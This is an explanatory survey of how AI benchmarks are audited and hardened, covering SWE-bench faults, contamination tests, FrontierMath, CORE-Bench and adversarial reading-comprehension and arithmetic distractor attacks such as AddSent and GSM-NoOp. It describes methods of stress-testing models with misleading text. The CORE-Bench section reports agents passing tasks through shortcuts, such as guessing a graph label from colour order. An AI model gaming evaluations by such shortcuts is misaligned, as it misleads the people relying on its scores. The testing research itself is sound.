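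On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers checking each one, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix need not have. For example, one set of tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description had not mentioned.

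These percentages are shares of the audited problems, which OpenAI picked because models struggled with them. They amount to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model could not pass any of those, its highest possible score would be about 84%, three points above the best score at the time.

The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is about 2.3 standard errors by the first formula, so the benchmark would not have counted as saturated on a purely statistical check. Its scores could still be used to tell models apart, but the differences no longer reflected programming ability very much.

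OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Programs that could run the code, supervised by a researcher, flagged 200 of them as broken, while a panel of engineers flagged 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

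The 30% of tasks called "broken" must include some that models can pass, because the best model scored 80.3%. If all of them were impossible, no model could have scored above 70%. Some tests were too weak to catch an incomplete repair, which raises scores instead of capping them. The engineers gave this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. In other tasks, a model might guess the unstated requirement or remember it.

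### Measuring contamination

OpenAI gave memorization as its other reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

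OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns, and used another model to judge whether their replies contained details that could only have come from training. GPT-5.2 reproduced the core of one human-written fix from a snippet of the bug report. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's description and fix from its identifier alone. This is strong evidence that all three had been trained on some of the problems, but it does not show how many points this added to their scores.

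Researchers can measure that gain by writing a new test of the same kind and comparing scores on the two. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They started from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that has been public since 2021, and had human writers produce about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k. They matched the two tests on how often people solve the problems, how many steps the solutions take and how large the answers are.

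Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. For a model with an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error of the difference between the two tests is 1.6 points, so sampling error could plausibly explain a drop of 2 points but not one of 8.

A drop could also mean that the new problems are slightly harder, and the same uncertainty affects ImageNetV2, a re-collected version of a well-known image test. However, harder problems should lower the scores of most models of similar ability, whereas the drops on GSM1k varied a good deal between model families. The GSM1k paper also measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of GSM8K. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, which suggests that memorization was at least part of the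 cause.

*GPT-6 Astra*, a post on noze's company blog, reports that OpenAI's 2026 model of the same name scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, but 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. This drop is far larger than any on GSM1k, but it is weaker evidence of contamination unless the rebuilt tasks are as easy as the old ones.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Another way to look for contamination is to withhold part of a benchmark from a developer from the start. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI, did this with FrontierMath, a set of original problems by professional mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Tier 4, the hardest part, was released in July 2025 with 50 problems, two of them public. OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has access to 28 of the other 48 and their solutions, but not to the remaining 20.

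Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 it could not. Contamination would produce the opposite pattern. The gap is 2.2 standard errors by the simple formula, but that formula is unreliable for groups this small. A two-sided exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07, and Epoch AI did not regard the difference as significant. On the easier tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. That gap is about 1.3 standard errors, as the smaller group had only 53 problems.

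Scores on Tier 4 rose fast. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Grok 4 scored 2% in July 2025, though network errors affected eight of the 48 problems. GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI then measured 19% for Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%.

In January 2026 Epoch AI found one Tier 4 problem with a faulty grader and another with a faulty statement. On 11 May it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. It released a corrected version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrections and 7 removals in Tier 4, and errors in 42% of problems across the whole benchmark, even though experts had written and vetted them. The corrections raised scores but left the ranking of the models broadly similar, according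 to a repost of Epoch AI's announcement in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Faulty problems can therefore distort models' scores more than their ranking.

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. OpenAI also described the tier as saturated. Grok 4 had scored 2% on the uncorrected version, but corrections to 19 of the 50 problems cannot account for most of the rise.

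Memory of the problems OpenAI had seen cannot explain the score either. Of the 43 problems left, 41 are private, so a score of 97.6% means 40 out of 41. OpenAI originally had no access to 20 of the problems. Even if the seven that Epoch AI removed were all among those 20, 13 remain, and a model that failed only one problem must have solved at least 12 of them. Unless Epoch AI has since shared those problems, this is good evidence of real ability on problems of this kind. But the Wilson interval for 40 out of 41 runs from about 87% to more than 99%, so a rival that scored 93% might be just as good.

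The problems are also limited because a program has to check each answer, so the model submits a number or a formula, not a proof. Epoch AI's next benchmark, described in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, asks for proofs. It uses 68 of the questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%).

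A solution to an open problem can't be in a model's training data before somebody finds it. Epoch AI reports that people and machines together had solved 17 of the problems by 29 October 2026. All the models it had evaluated were trained on data from June or earlier, which predates the first of those solutions. Later models may learn the published proofs, so the benchmark loses this protection as more problems are solved.

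Tests like this are also expensive. A May 2026 newsletter, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, argues that new reasoning benchmarks must give up at least one familiar convenience: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, or human experts who do better than the models.

### CORE-Bench after saturation

Researchers can also keep using a saturated benchmark but measure something other than accuracy. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) does this with CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce published research. The agent is a language model with a scaffold, the software that lets it run commands and edit files. The agent receives a paper's code and data, and must get the code working and answer questions about the results.

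CORE-Bench had 45 tasks, and accuracy on it was close to the ceiling once Nicholas Carlini, an outside researcher, had corrected some grading errors. Nadgir and colleagues searched the agents' logs and found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, including four tasks with both. To answer one question, an agent had to give the label of the blue line in a graph, which it could guess because the plotting software assigns colours in a fixed order. Earlier agents had rarely exposed such faults because they often got stuck installing the software. The researchers removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added 10 to make a 39-task version, CORE-Bench v1.1. The best agent solved all 39 and several others missed only one, so the high scores had not depended on the faults.

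Nadgir and colleagues then tested whether this ability carried over to other disciplines. The original tasks came from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. A second set, CORE-Bench OOD (for "out-of-distribution"), has ten tasks from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. Twelve agents, all using OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold with different models and settings, scored between 84% and 100%. They concluded that the second set was also saturated, because the top five scores were statistically indistinguishable.

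That condition is easy to meet with 19 tasks. The fifth-best agent scored 10.5 points below the best, and even a gap of 28 points would have met the condition under the formula from Akhtar and colleagues, which here treats 19 tasks as about four. The averages are more informative. The 12 agents averaged 94% on CORE-Bench v1.1 and 91% on the new set, so performance didn't collapse, although a moderate decline would be hard to detect.

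The way the researchers cleaned the new set may also have inflated the agents' scores. They removed the last five tasks after looking for errors among those that Codex agents had failed. This is a sensible way to find faulty tasks, but it misses those that agents passed for the wrong reason. The shift was also modest. The new tasks came from a different field but were of the same type, so the result is evidence of transfer across subjects but not across skills.

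Other measurements separated the agents better than accuracy did. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high effort both scored 97.4% on v1.1, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less to run. GPT-5.4 at medium effort scored 94.9% with Codex CLI and 51.3% with another scaffold, CORE-Agent, so a score reflects both the model and the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both CORE-Agent and a third scaffold, OpenCode, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks, with each combination solving six that the other failed.

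The researchers also ran five agents five more times each and asked them how confident they were. The agents succeeded on 93% of attempts but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence fell when commands failed along the way, even though those failures had no bearing on whether the final answer was right. Their confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A user of these agents would have the problem Liang described in his interview, that the system is usually right but gives no useful warning when it is wrong.

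Finally, the team tested whether an agent helps people reproduce results faster. Five people reproduced results from 20 papers in 50 sessions, 25 with an agent and 25 alone. Working alone took 2.11 times as long. The true difference may be larger, because five of the solo sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with an agent did. But the participants had co-authored the study and knew when they had an agent, and the experiment measured how long they took, not whether their results were correct.

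## What did misleading sentences reveal about reading-comprehension models?

A program can often answer a question about a paragraph by finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question. This works on an ordinary test when no other sentence matches equally well. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) added a sentence that shared many words with the question but was about something else. The average score of sixteen published models fell by more than half, while people mostly ignored the added sentence.

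### SQuAD and the F1 score

The test was SQuAD, a 107,785-question benchmark from Liang's group. Every answer is a span, an unbroken run of words from the accompanying paragraph, and the model has to choose where it starts and ends.

A span can be partly right, so researchers usually score it with F1. Precision $P$ is the share of the predicted words that belong to the correct answer, and recall $R$ is the share of the correct answer's words that the prediction includes. Then

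$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If the correct answer is "John Elway" and a model returns "quarterback John Elway", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. Exact match, a stricter measure, would score that answer 0. The benchmark score is the average F1 over all questions, multiplied by 100. In mid-2017 the best system scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2.

### How AddSent writes a misleading sentence

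Liang's slides on this work use a paragraph saying that some Huguenot settlers arrived at the Cape as late as 1700, after which the numbers declined. The question is when the number of new Huguenot colonists declined, and the correct answer is 1700. Jia and Liang's main procedure, AddSent, adds a sentence saying that the number of old Acadian colonists declined after 1675. A model that had answered 1700 then answers 1675.

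The procedure has four steps:

1. A program alters the question so that it asks about something else. It swaps nouns and adjectives for their antonyms, and names and numbers for words that occur in similar contexts. "New" becomes "old" and "Huguenot" becomes "Acadian".
2. The program invents an answer. It sorts the correct answer into one of 26 types, such as a person or a date, and looks up a fake answer that the researchers chose for that type.
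3. About 50 hand-written grammar rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement.
4. Five crowdworkers independently correct the statement's grammar. Three more throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer.

AddSent then puts each surviving sentence at the end of the paragraph in turn, runs the model, and keeps the sentence that produces the worst answer. This is the worst-case risk from earlier, with an allowed set $A(x)$ of at most five altered paragraphs. The sentences can be odd. For a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution, one sentence states that "the NBC division of Central Park" handles foreign distribution. The test is still fair because the added sentence doesn't change the correct answer.

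The misleading sentences revealed a fault that Jia and Liang call overstability, meaning that a model fails to react when a changed word makes a sentence irrelevant. Attacks on images usually exploit the opposite fault, where a model reacts to changes too small to matter.

They also built a weaker attack, AddOneSent, which picks one of the approved sentences at random and so needs no access to the model. A stronger attack, AddAny, ignores grammar and searches for the ten words that most lower the model's F1 score. It starts with random common words and goes through the positions one at a time, trying 20 other common words and every word in the question. At each position it keeps the word that gives the lowest expected F1, calculated from the model's probabilities. The result is gibberish full of words from the question. A variant called AddCommon uses only common words.

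### What happened to the scores

Jia and Liang developed the attacks using four models (two versions each of BiDAF and Match-LSTM), then tried AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve more. All the scores come from a random sample of 1,000 SQuAD questions.

| Test | Sixteen models (average F1) | Four main models (average F1) | People (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 75.4 | 75.7 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | 46.6 | 43.4 | 89.2 |
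| AddSent | 36.4 | 31.3 | 79.5 |
| AddCommon | not run | 46.1 | not run |
| AddAny | not run | 6.7 | not run |

People lost 13 points on AddSent, mostly because it keeps the worst of up to five attempts and people make occasional slips, rather than because the added sentences misled them. Someone who errs on 5% of questions has a 23% chance of at least one error in five independent attempts. When people answered correctly at first and then failed under AddSent, they took their answer from the added sentence only 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the four main models. AddOneSent gives a fairer comparison. The models lost 29 points on it, and people lost 3.4.

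The questions the models still answered correctly also suggest that the models were matching words. The ensemble version of BiDAF, which combines several copies of the model, was right more often when the question repeated a phrase from the original paragraph. The question shared a run of four words with the paragraph in 41.5% of the model's successes, against 21.0% of its failures. The model also did better on short questions. When one word of a short question is changed, the false sentence has few words in common with the question, whereas with a long question it still has many.

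A faulty attack could have caused the same drop, for instance by adding sentences that really answered the questions. Jia and Liang read 100 of BiDAF's failures and found one such case, in which the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

The AddAny figure warrants more caution because the search is tailored to one model. Word strings generated against the single-model version of BiDAF cut its score to 4.8, but Match-LSTM still scored 58.4 on them. AddSent's sentences transferred much better between models, which is stronger evidence of a shared weakness.

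The attack also changed the ranking, so the top model on the ordinary test was not the best on paragraphs with distracting text. ReasoNet, an ensemble, had the highest ordinary score, 81.1, but fell to 39.4 under AddSent. The single version of Mnemonic Reader fell from 78.5 to 46.6, the best AddSent result of the sixteen models.

### Training on the misleading sentences

An obvious remedy is to show the model such sentences during training. Jia and Liang ran the first three steps of AddSent on the training set, without the human corrections, and trained BiDAF from scratch on the original and altered examples together. Its score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, with almost no loss on ordinary paragraphs.

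They then changed the attack by putting the false sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end and using different fake answers, so that a question about a person got "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The retrained model scored 39.2 on this version, against 34.3 for a model that had never seen a misleading sentence. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject a few stock answers, new shortcuts that work only against the attack that generated the training data.

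### Questions with no answer

In SQuAD the answer is always in the paragraph, so a model can pick the most likely span without checking that the text supports it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 questions that the paragraph doesn't answer. A model earns credit on these only by declining to answer.

Crowdworkers wrote these unanswerable questions and had to make sure each paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and, right after it, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the paragraph doesn't give. When systems or people wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers were exactly the wrong answer the question's author had in mind.

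The best of the three systems tested scored 85.8 on the original SQuAD and 66.3 on the new version, even after training on unanswerable questions. A program that always declined to answer would have scored 48.9 on the new version. Questions that a program had made unanswerable by swapping words were much easier. The same system scored 89.6 on a test that mixed them with ordinary questions. The unanswerable questions written by people evidently lacked clues that were present in the rule-written ones.

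People scored 89.5, so their lead over the best system grew from 5.4 points to 23.2. Part of that growth comes from a change in how human performance was measured. The human score on SQuAD 2.0 is a majority vote over almost five answers per question, while the older score is for one person working alone and probably understates what people can do. The researchers also checked 100 "unanswerable" questions and found that 7 did have an answer.

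The gap closed within about 13 months of the dataset's release. Google's BERT scored 83.1 later in 2018, and by July 2019 several systems had passed the human score. Unlike the sixteen models of 2017, these systems were pretrained, meaning they learned from a large body of ordinary text before being trained on SQuAD questions.

### Bowman's objection

Pretraining also helped against misleading sentences, but many researchers kept citing Jia and Liang's 2017 results as if they described current models. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) calls this underclaiming. Its examples include an award-winning 2020 paper that cited Jia and Liang to support a statement about "current deep learning systems", although Jia and Liang had tested only models from before pretraining became standard.

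Stanford HAI's *Grading on a Curve?* (2020), written for a general audience, makes a similar mistake. It presents the experiment as a response to headlines in early 2018 about Microsoft and Alibaba systems beating the human score on SQuAD, but Jia and Liang had published their results months earlier, in July 2017.

Bowman lists two newer models that other researchers had tested on the same sentences. Under AddSent, ReasoNet had scored 39 out of 100, while XLNet, from 2019, scored 69. He knew of no results for the best models of 2021. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, later trained and tested 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters, and their best result extends this series of scores.

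| Reader | Year of model or study | Original F1 | AddOneSent F1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet ensemble | 2017 | 81 | 50 | 31 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 72 | 15 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 77 | 12 |
| Best model in Gupta and colleagues | 2023 | 94 | 85 | 9 |
| People | 2017 | 93 | 89 | 3 |

Bowman was right that the 2017 figures no longer described the models people were using, but the weakness remained. The best model of 2023 scored slightly higher than people on ordinary paragraphs, yet lost more than twice as many points as they did when a single irrelevant sentence was added. In a later table in Liang's slides, BERT's score fell from 93.2 to 70.7, a larger drop than in Bowman's table, while the human score fell from 92.6 to 89.2. The human scores match those for AddOneSent. The two BERT drops aren't directly comparable, because the BERT in Bowman's table was the smaller version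 and started from a lower score.

He also found that this kind of research lags behind new models. In a random sample of ten papers analysing pretrained models at a 2021 conference, none had studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five had studied only BERT. Careful analysis takes time, so a reader who surveys the literature will tend to compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. Bowman argues that this does practical harm, because a company that can see its system working has little reason to trust critics who say it can't understand language, and may then ignore their warnings about real problems such as bias.

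### Irrelevant clauses in mathematics problems

The best-known recent version of the test uses arithmetic. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. For another set, GSM-NoOp, the researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, since the smaller kiwis still count, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted five and answered 185. When problems included irrelevant clauses like this one, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%. The score of o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%, and that of the much smaller Phi-3-mini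 fell from 80.7% to 18.0%.

Solved examples in the prompt didn't reliably help. In one experiment, models first saw eight worked versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause, which should have shown them which numbers mattered. Some weak models improved a lot, but others scored about the same. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data and were incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

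*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) challenged the statistics behind that conclusion. It re-examined the main GSM-Symbolic set, which changes only names and numbers, and found a significant effect for 8 of 20 models. The new versions also tended to use larger numbers, which partly or fully explained the decline in several cases. Only two models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns.

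This weakens the general claim about reasoning but not the result for irrelevant clauses, where the drops are far larger. Because the 50 versions of a template resemble one another, GSM-NoOp could be treated as only 100 independent questions. Even then, GPT-4o's 32-point loss is about six standard errors.

A more serious problem for GSM-NoOp is that the added clauses may not always be irrelevant. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but both o1 models subtracted the donated items. That is a mistake if the question is about the purchase, but a person might reasonably wonder why the donation was mentioned. Mirzadeh and colleagues don't report how people score on these problems, whereas Jia and Liang had human scores to show that their sentences were fair.

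Outsiders can't easily count the ambiguous cases because Apple, where most of the team worked, did not release GSM-NoOp. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rebuilt version for testing models from 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a distracting clause for each of 1,000 questions, and 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then helped to screen out clauses that were ambiguous or actually relevant. Using a second company's model reduces the risk that both models miss the same flaws, but this isn't human review.

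### Distraction in newer reasoning models

Generated problems avoid some of this ambiguity. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) represents each problem as a graph in which quantities are points and arrows show which quantities depend on others. The correct solution follows one path through the graph, so the researchers know that adding irrelevant quantities off that path won't change the answer. They can also check each step of a model's solution.

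The error rate grew with the number of distractors $m$ roughly as $m^{\delta}$, where the exponent $\delta$ was larger for problems that needed more steps. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, four times as many distractors would double the error rate. The distractors caused models to make arithmetic mistakes as well as to choose the wrong quantities.

Models trained for long reasoning are less affected by distractors. *DAGGER* (2026) added distractors to problems in Bangla. The accuracy of a small conventional model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set. Reasoning models lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points, but produced about five times as much text as standard models. The most damaging distractors gave quantities for a different person or thing from the one in the question, much like a sentence about Acadians in a paragraph about Huguenots.

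The widest of these tests is NoisyBench, from Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*. It takes 11 existing datasets, including reading, mathematics and tool use, and adds a random document, an unrelated conversation, or a misleading text that a language model wrote for that particular question. The paper reports a performance drop of "up to 80%", which needs some unpacking. It is a relative drop in the harmonic mean of the 11 scores,

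$$H = \frac{11}{1/x_1 + 1/x_2 + \dots + 1/x_{11}},$$

and a single score near zero can pull this average down almost by itself. The model with the 80% drop, a small one based on Llama, scored 0.8 on one tool-use test. Its harmonic mean fell from 32.4 to 6.3, but its ordinary average fell from about 48 to 27, a relative drop of 45%.

On the 2025 edition of AIME, a US mathematics competition with 30 problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.7% without misleading text and 83.2% with it. This difference of one or two problems could be chance. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 76.0% to 41.4% on the same problems, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

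Gemini 2.5 Pro had some of its largest drops in score on reading tests. On MultihopRAG, where a model must combine information from several documents, it scored 84% normally, 81% with a random document and 33% with a misleading one. Unrelated text therefore had little effect, but text written to resemble an answer sharply lowered the score of even a strong reasoning model from 2025.

This may not be the failure that Jia and Liang found. Their crowdworkers rejected any sentence that contradicted the correct answer, whereas Lee and colleagues describe a filter for distractors that help to solve the problem. If the misleading document gives a false answer to the question itself, a model that repeats it has trusted the wrong source, as a careful person with no other information might. Bowman's warning about dates also applies, since newer models have replaced those in the study.

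Lee and colleagues also report that, with distractors present, accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning might give a model more chances to use the wrong information. But models also tend to write more on problems that are hard for them, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

Training models to handle misleading text has given mixed results. In the 2025 study with generated problems, training on difficult distractors helped on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of problem, unlike Jia and Liang's retraining of BiDAF. When Lee and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate good answers to noisy questions, its average score with misleading text fell from 24.6 to 16.7. Rewarding correct final answers raised the average to 31.5, and also rewarding the model for identifying helpful information in its reasoning raised it to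 33.4.

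## What makes a harder test set informative and not merely harder?

A model may score low on a hard test because it lacks an ability the task requires, because the questions are ambiguous, or because someone picked the questions because this particular model gets them wrong. A test set is diagnostic if a failure on it points to a particular missing ability. The SQuAD attack met that standard, because a model that took its answer from one of the misleading sentences had evidently matched words. Other ways of building harder data vary considerably in how much a failure reveals.

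### Small edits that change the answer

Jia and Liang changed the paragraph but kept the correct answer the same. In a contrast set, small edits change the correct answer, so the model's answer should change too. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, built such sets for ten language datasets. In one of these, NLVR2, a model sees a sentence and two photographs and decides whether the sentence is true. One true sentence describes two chow dogs, alike in colour and pose, face to face in one image. In separate versions, the researchers changed "two" to "three", "chow dogs" to "cats" or "similarly-colored" to "differently-colored", or replaced a photograph. Each change makes the sentence false but leaves almost everything else in place, including most of the patterns a model might use as a shortcut.

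Consistency is the share of sets in which a model is right about the original and every edited version. The LXMERT model scored 76.4% on the original NLVR2 test and 61.1% on the edited versions, but its consistency was only 30.1%. Much of the drop from 61.1% to 30.1% comes from requiring several correct answers at once. A set contains about two edited versions on average, so a model with the same accuracies whose mistakes were spread at random would be consistent about 27% of the time.

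Consistency, the share of pairs in which a model gets both sentences right, is more informative in a test of grammar. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". A parser, a program that identifies such relations, had scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark but scored 64.7% on the original sentences in this test and 46.0% on the edited ones. If its errors on the two sentences were independent, it would get both right in about 30% of pairs, but it did so in only 17.3%. A parser that used only the words "demanded talks with" would choose the same attachment both times and never get both right. The low consistency therefore suggests that this parser mostly ignored what came after "with".

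Edited items might simply be harder than the originals, so Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of the datasets. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points on the edited items, while the models' scores fell by 4.6 to 15.2. The largest model loss, 25.7 points, was on DROP, a reading test with no human comparison. Some of the DROP edits added reasoning steps, which could make a question harder for anyone. But the researchers had labelled each edit by type, and the model did better on questions with added steps (an F1 of 67.5) than on those that changed the order of events (47.3).

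A good score on a contrast set proves less than a bad one. Nobody can write every possible edit, so a model that passes may still fail on one that the experts didn't think of.

### Templates for one ability at a time

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method that borrows from software testing. The tester chooses an ability, such as handling negation, and writes a template such as `I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}`. A program then fills the gaps with every combination of words from supplied lists. One result is "I didn't love the food", which a sentiment classifier should label negative. Google's commercial system failed on 76.4% of the sentences from this template.

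Other CheckList tests compare a model's answers to two versions of an input, so they need no labels. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet about an airline should not affect its sentiment, but swapping locations changed the Google system's answer in 20.8% of cases. Adding a sentence such as "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive, but the system's rating rose noticeably in 34.6% of cases.

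A failed CheckList test shows the developer which kind of sentence causes trouble. In one experiment, people using CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. It is less clear whether a failure means the model lacks an ability. BERT failed on 94.6% of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", but its training data for this task contained only positive and negative examples. Its answer counted as neutral if it gave "positive" a probability between one third and two thirds. The result shows that BERT can't be trusted to report neutral sentiment, but it doesn't show that BERT misunderstood the sentences.

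A passing result can also be misleading. One test for programs that detect duplicate questions pairs a question about someone's life before becoming an agent with the same question about her life afterwards. BERT failed every pair, while RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, failed none. But all the pairs have the same correct answer, so a program that always replied "not a duplicate" would also pass. RoBERTa failed 34.4% of the cases in another test that also depended on telling "before" from "after".

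### Examples written to fool a model

Experts can only write tests for faults they think of. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers to search for faults in a particular model. The task is natural language inference, in which a model reads a short text and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. A worker receives the text and one of these labels, writes a statement that fits the label, and immediately sees how the model classifies it. If the model is right, the worker tries again, with at most five tries in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model is wrong, two other people check the label, and a third settles any disagreement. The test set contains only statements that fooled the model and passed this check.

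One text describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. That follows from the text, but the model answered "neither".

The first round targeted BERT. Nie and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on data that included the first round's examples, made it the target of the second round, and repeated the process for a third. In Dynabench, a later suite of benchmarks, people also try to fool a reference model.

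A failure on such a test shows that a person could find a fault, but not what the fault is. The worker who wrote about the goose guessed that the word "believe" had misled the model. To make the failures more informative, *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) labels the development examples from all three rounds by the kinds of inference they require, so researchers can compare models on each kind.

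### Why one model's errors make an unfair ranking

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, objected that a model can get the highest score on such a test by making different errors from the target model, even if it doesn't make fewer. Suppose models A and B each answer 900 of 1,000 items correctly, and 20 of their errors are on the same items. Model C answers only 800 correctly, and its errors are unrelated to theirs.

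| Model | All 1,000 items | A's 100 errors | B's 100 errors | All 180 items that A or B missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% | 80% | 44% |
| B | 90% | 80% | 0% | 44% |
| C | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Models A and B are equally good, and model C makes twice as many mistakes as either. On a test made from A's errors, B beats A by 80 points and C ties with B. Pooling the errors of A and B makes the test fair to those two, but C then scores far above both.

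The scores on Adversarial NLI show the same distortion. With the same training data, RoBERTa scored about 4 points higher than BERT on MNLI, an ordinary test of inference. On the first-round test, which targeted BERT, RoBERTa scored 47.6% and BERT scored zero by construction. The second round targeted RoBERTa, which scored 19.3%. A BERT model that had also trained on the first round's examples scored 32.6%, about the 33% expected from guessing.

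Bowman and Dahl add that this kind of selection can remove examples of whatever the target model already does well. A new model could then lack one of those skills without scoring lower.

Nie and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. In the later rounds, they trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random starting points and picked one at random for each attempt, which made it harder for workers to exploit the quirks of a single copy. The copies still scored well below chance on the resulting tests, and the researchers concluded that the faults were common to that class of model. BERT's results support this conclusion, since it scored 28.9% on the second-round test before it was trained on any of the workers' examples, which means it misclassified most of the statements that RoBERTa had. But the two models are closely related, and one with a different design might not share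 their faults.

Another answer is to run repeated rounds. If a model does well only because its errors differ from the previous target's, researchers can make it the next target, so that people look for its errors instead. They can then compare models by how hard each is to fool. The share of attempts that fooled the model and passed the check fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second, and the average number of tries rose from 3.4 to 6.4. The comparison is rough, because the limit on tries and the pay also rose. Bowman and Dahl accept a version in which people periodically attack each of several systems separately and researchers use an ordinary test in between.

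### Four criteria for a benchmark

Bowman and Dahl would rather repair ordinary test sets than abandon them. They propose four criteria:

1. A clearly higher score should be strong evidence that a model is better at the task, and the advantage should carry over to any other reasonable test of it.
2. The labels should be correct and unambiguous. Most Americans would deny that "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich", but some officials have argued otherwise. A benchmark should drop such items or allow for the disagreement.
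3. The test should be large enough, or hard enough, to detect any difference between models that matters.
4. The benchmark should not reward models for harmful social biases. Since no single test can cover them all, Bowman and Dahl suggest separate tests for particular biases alongside the main score.

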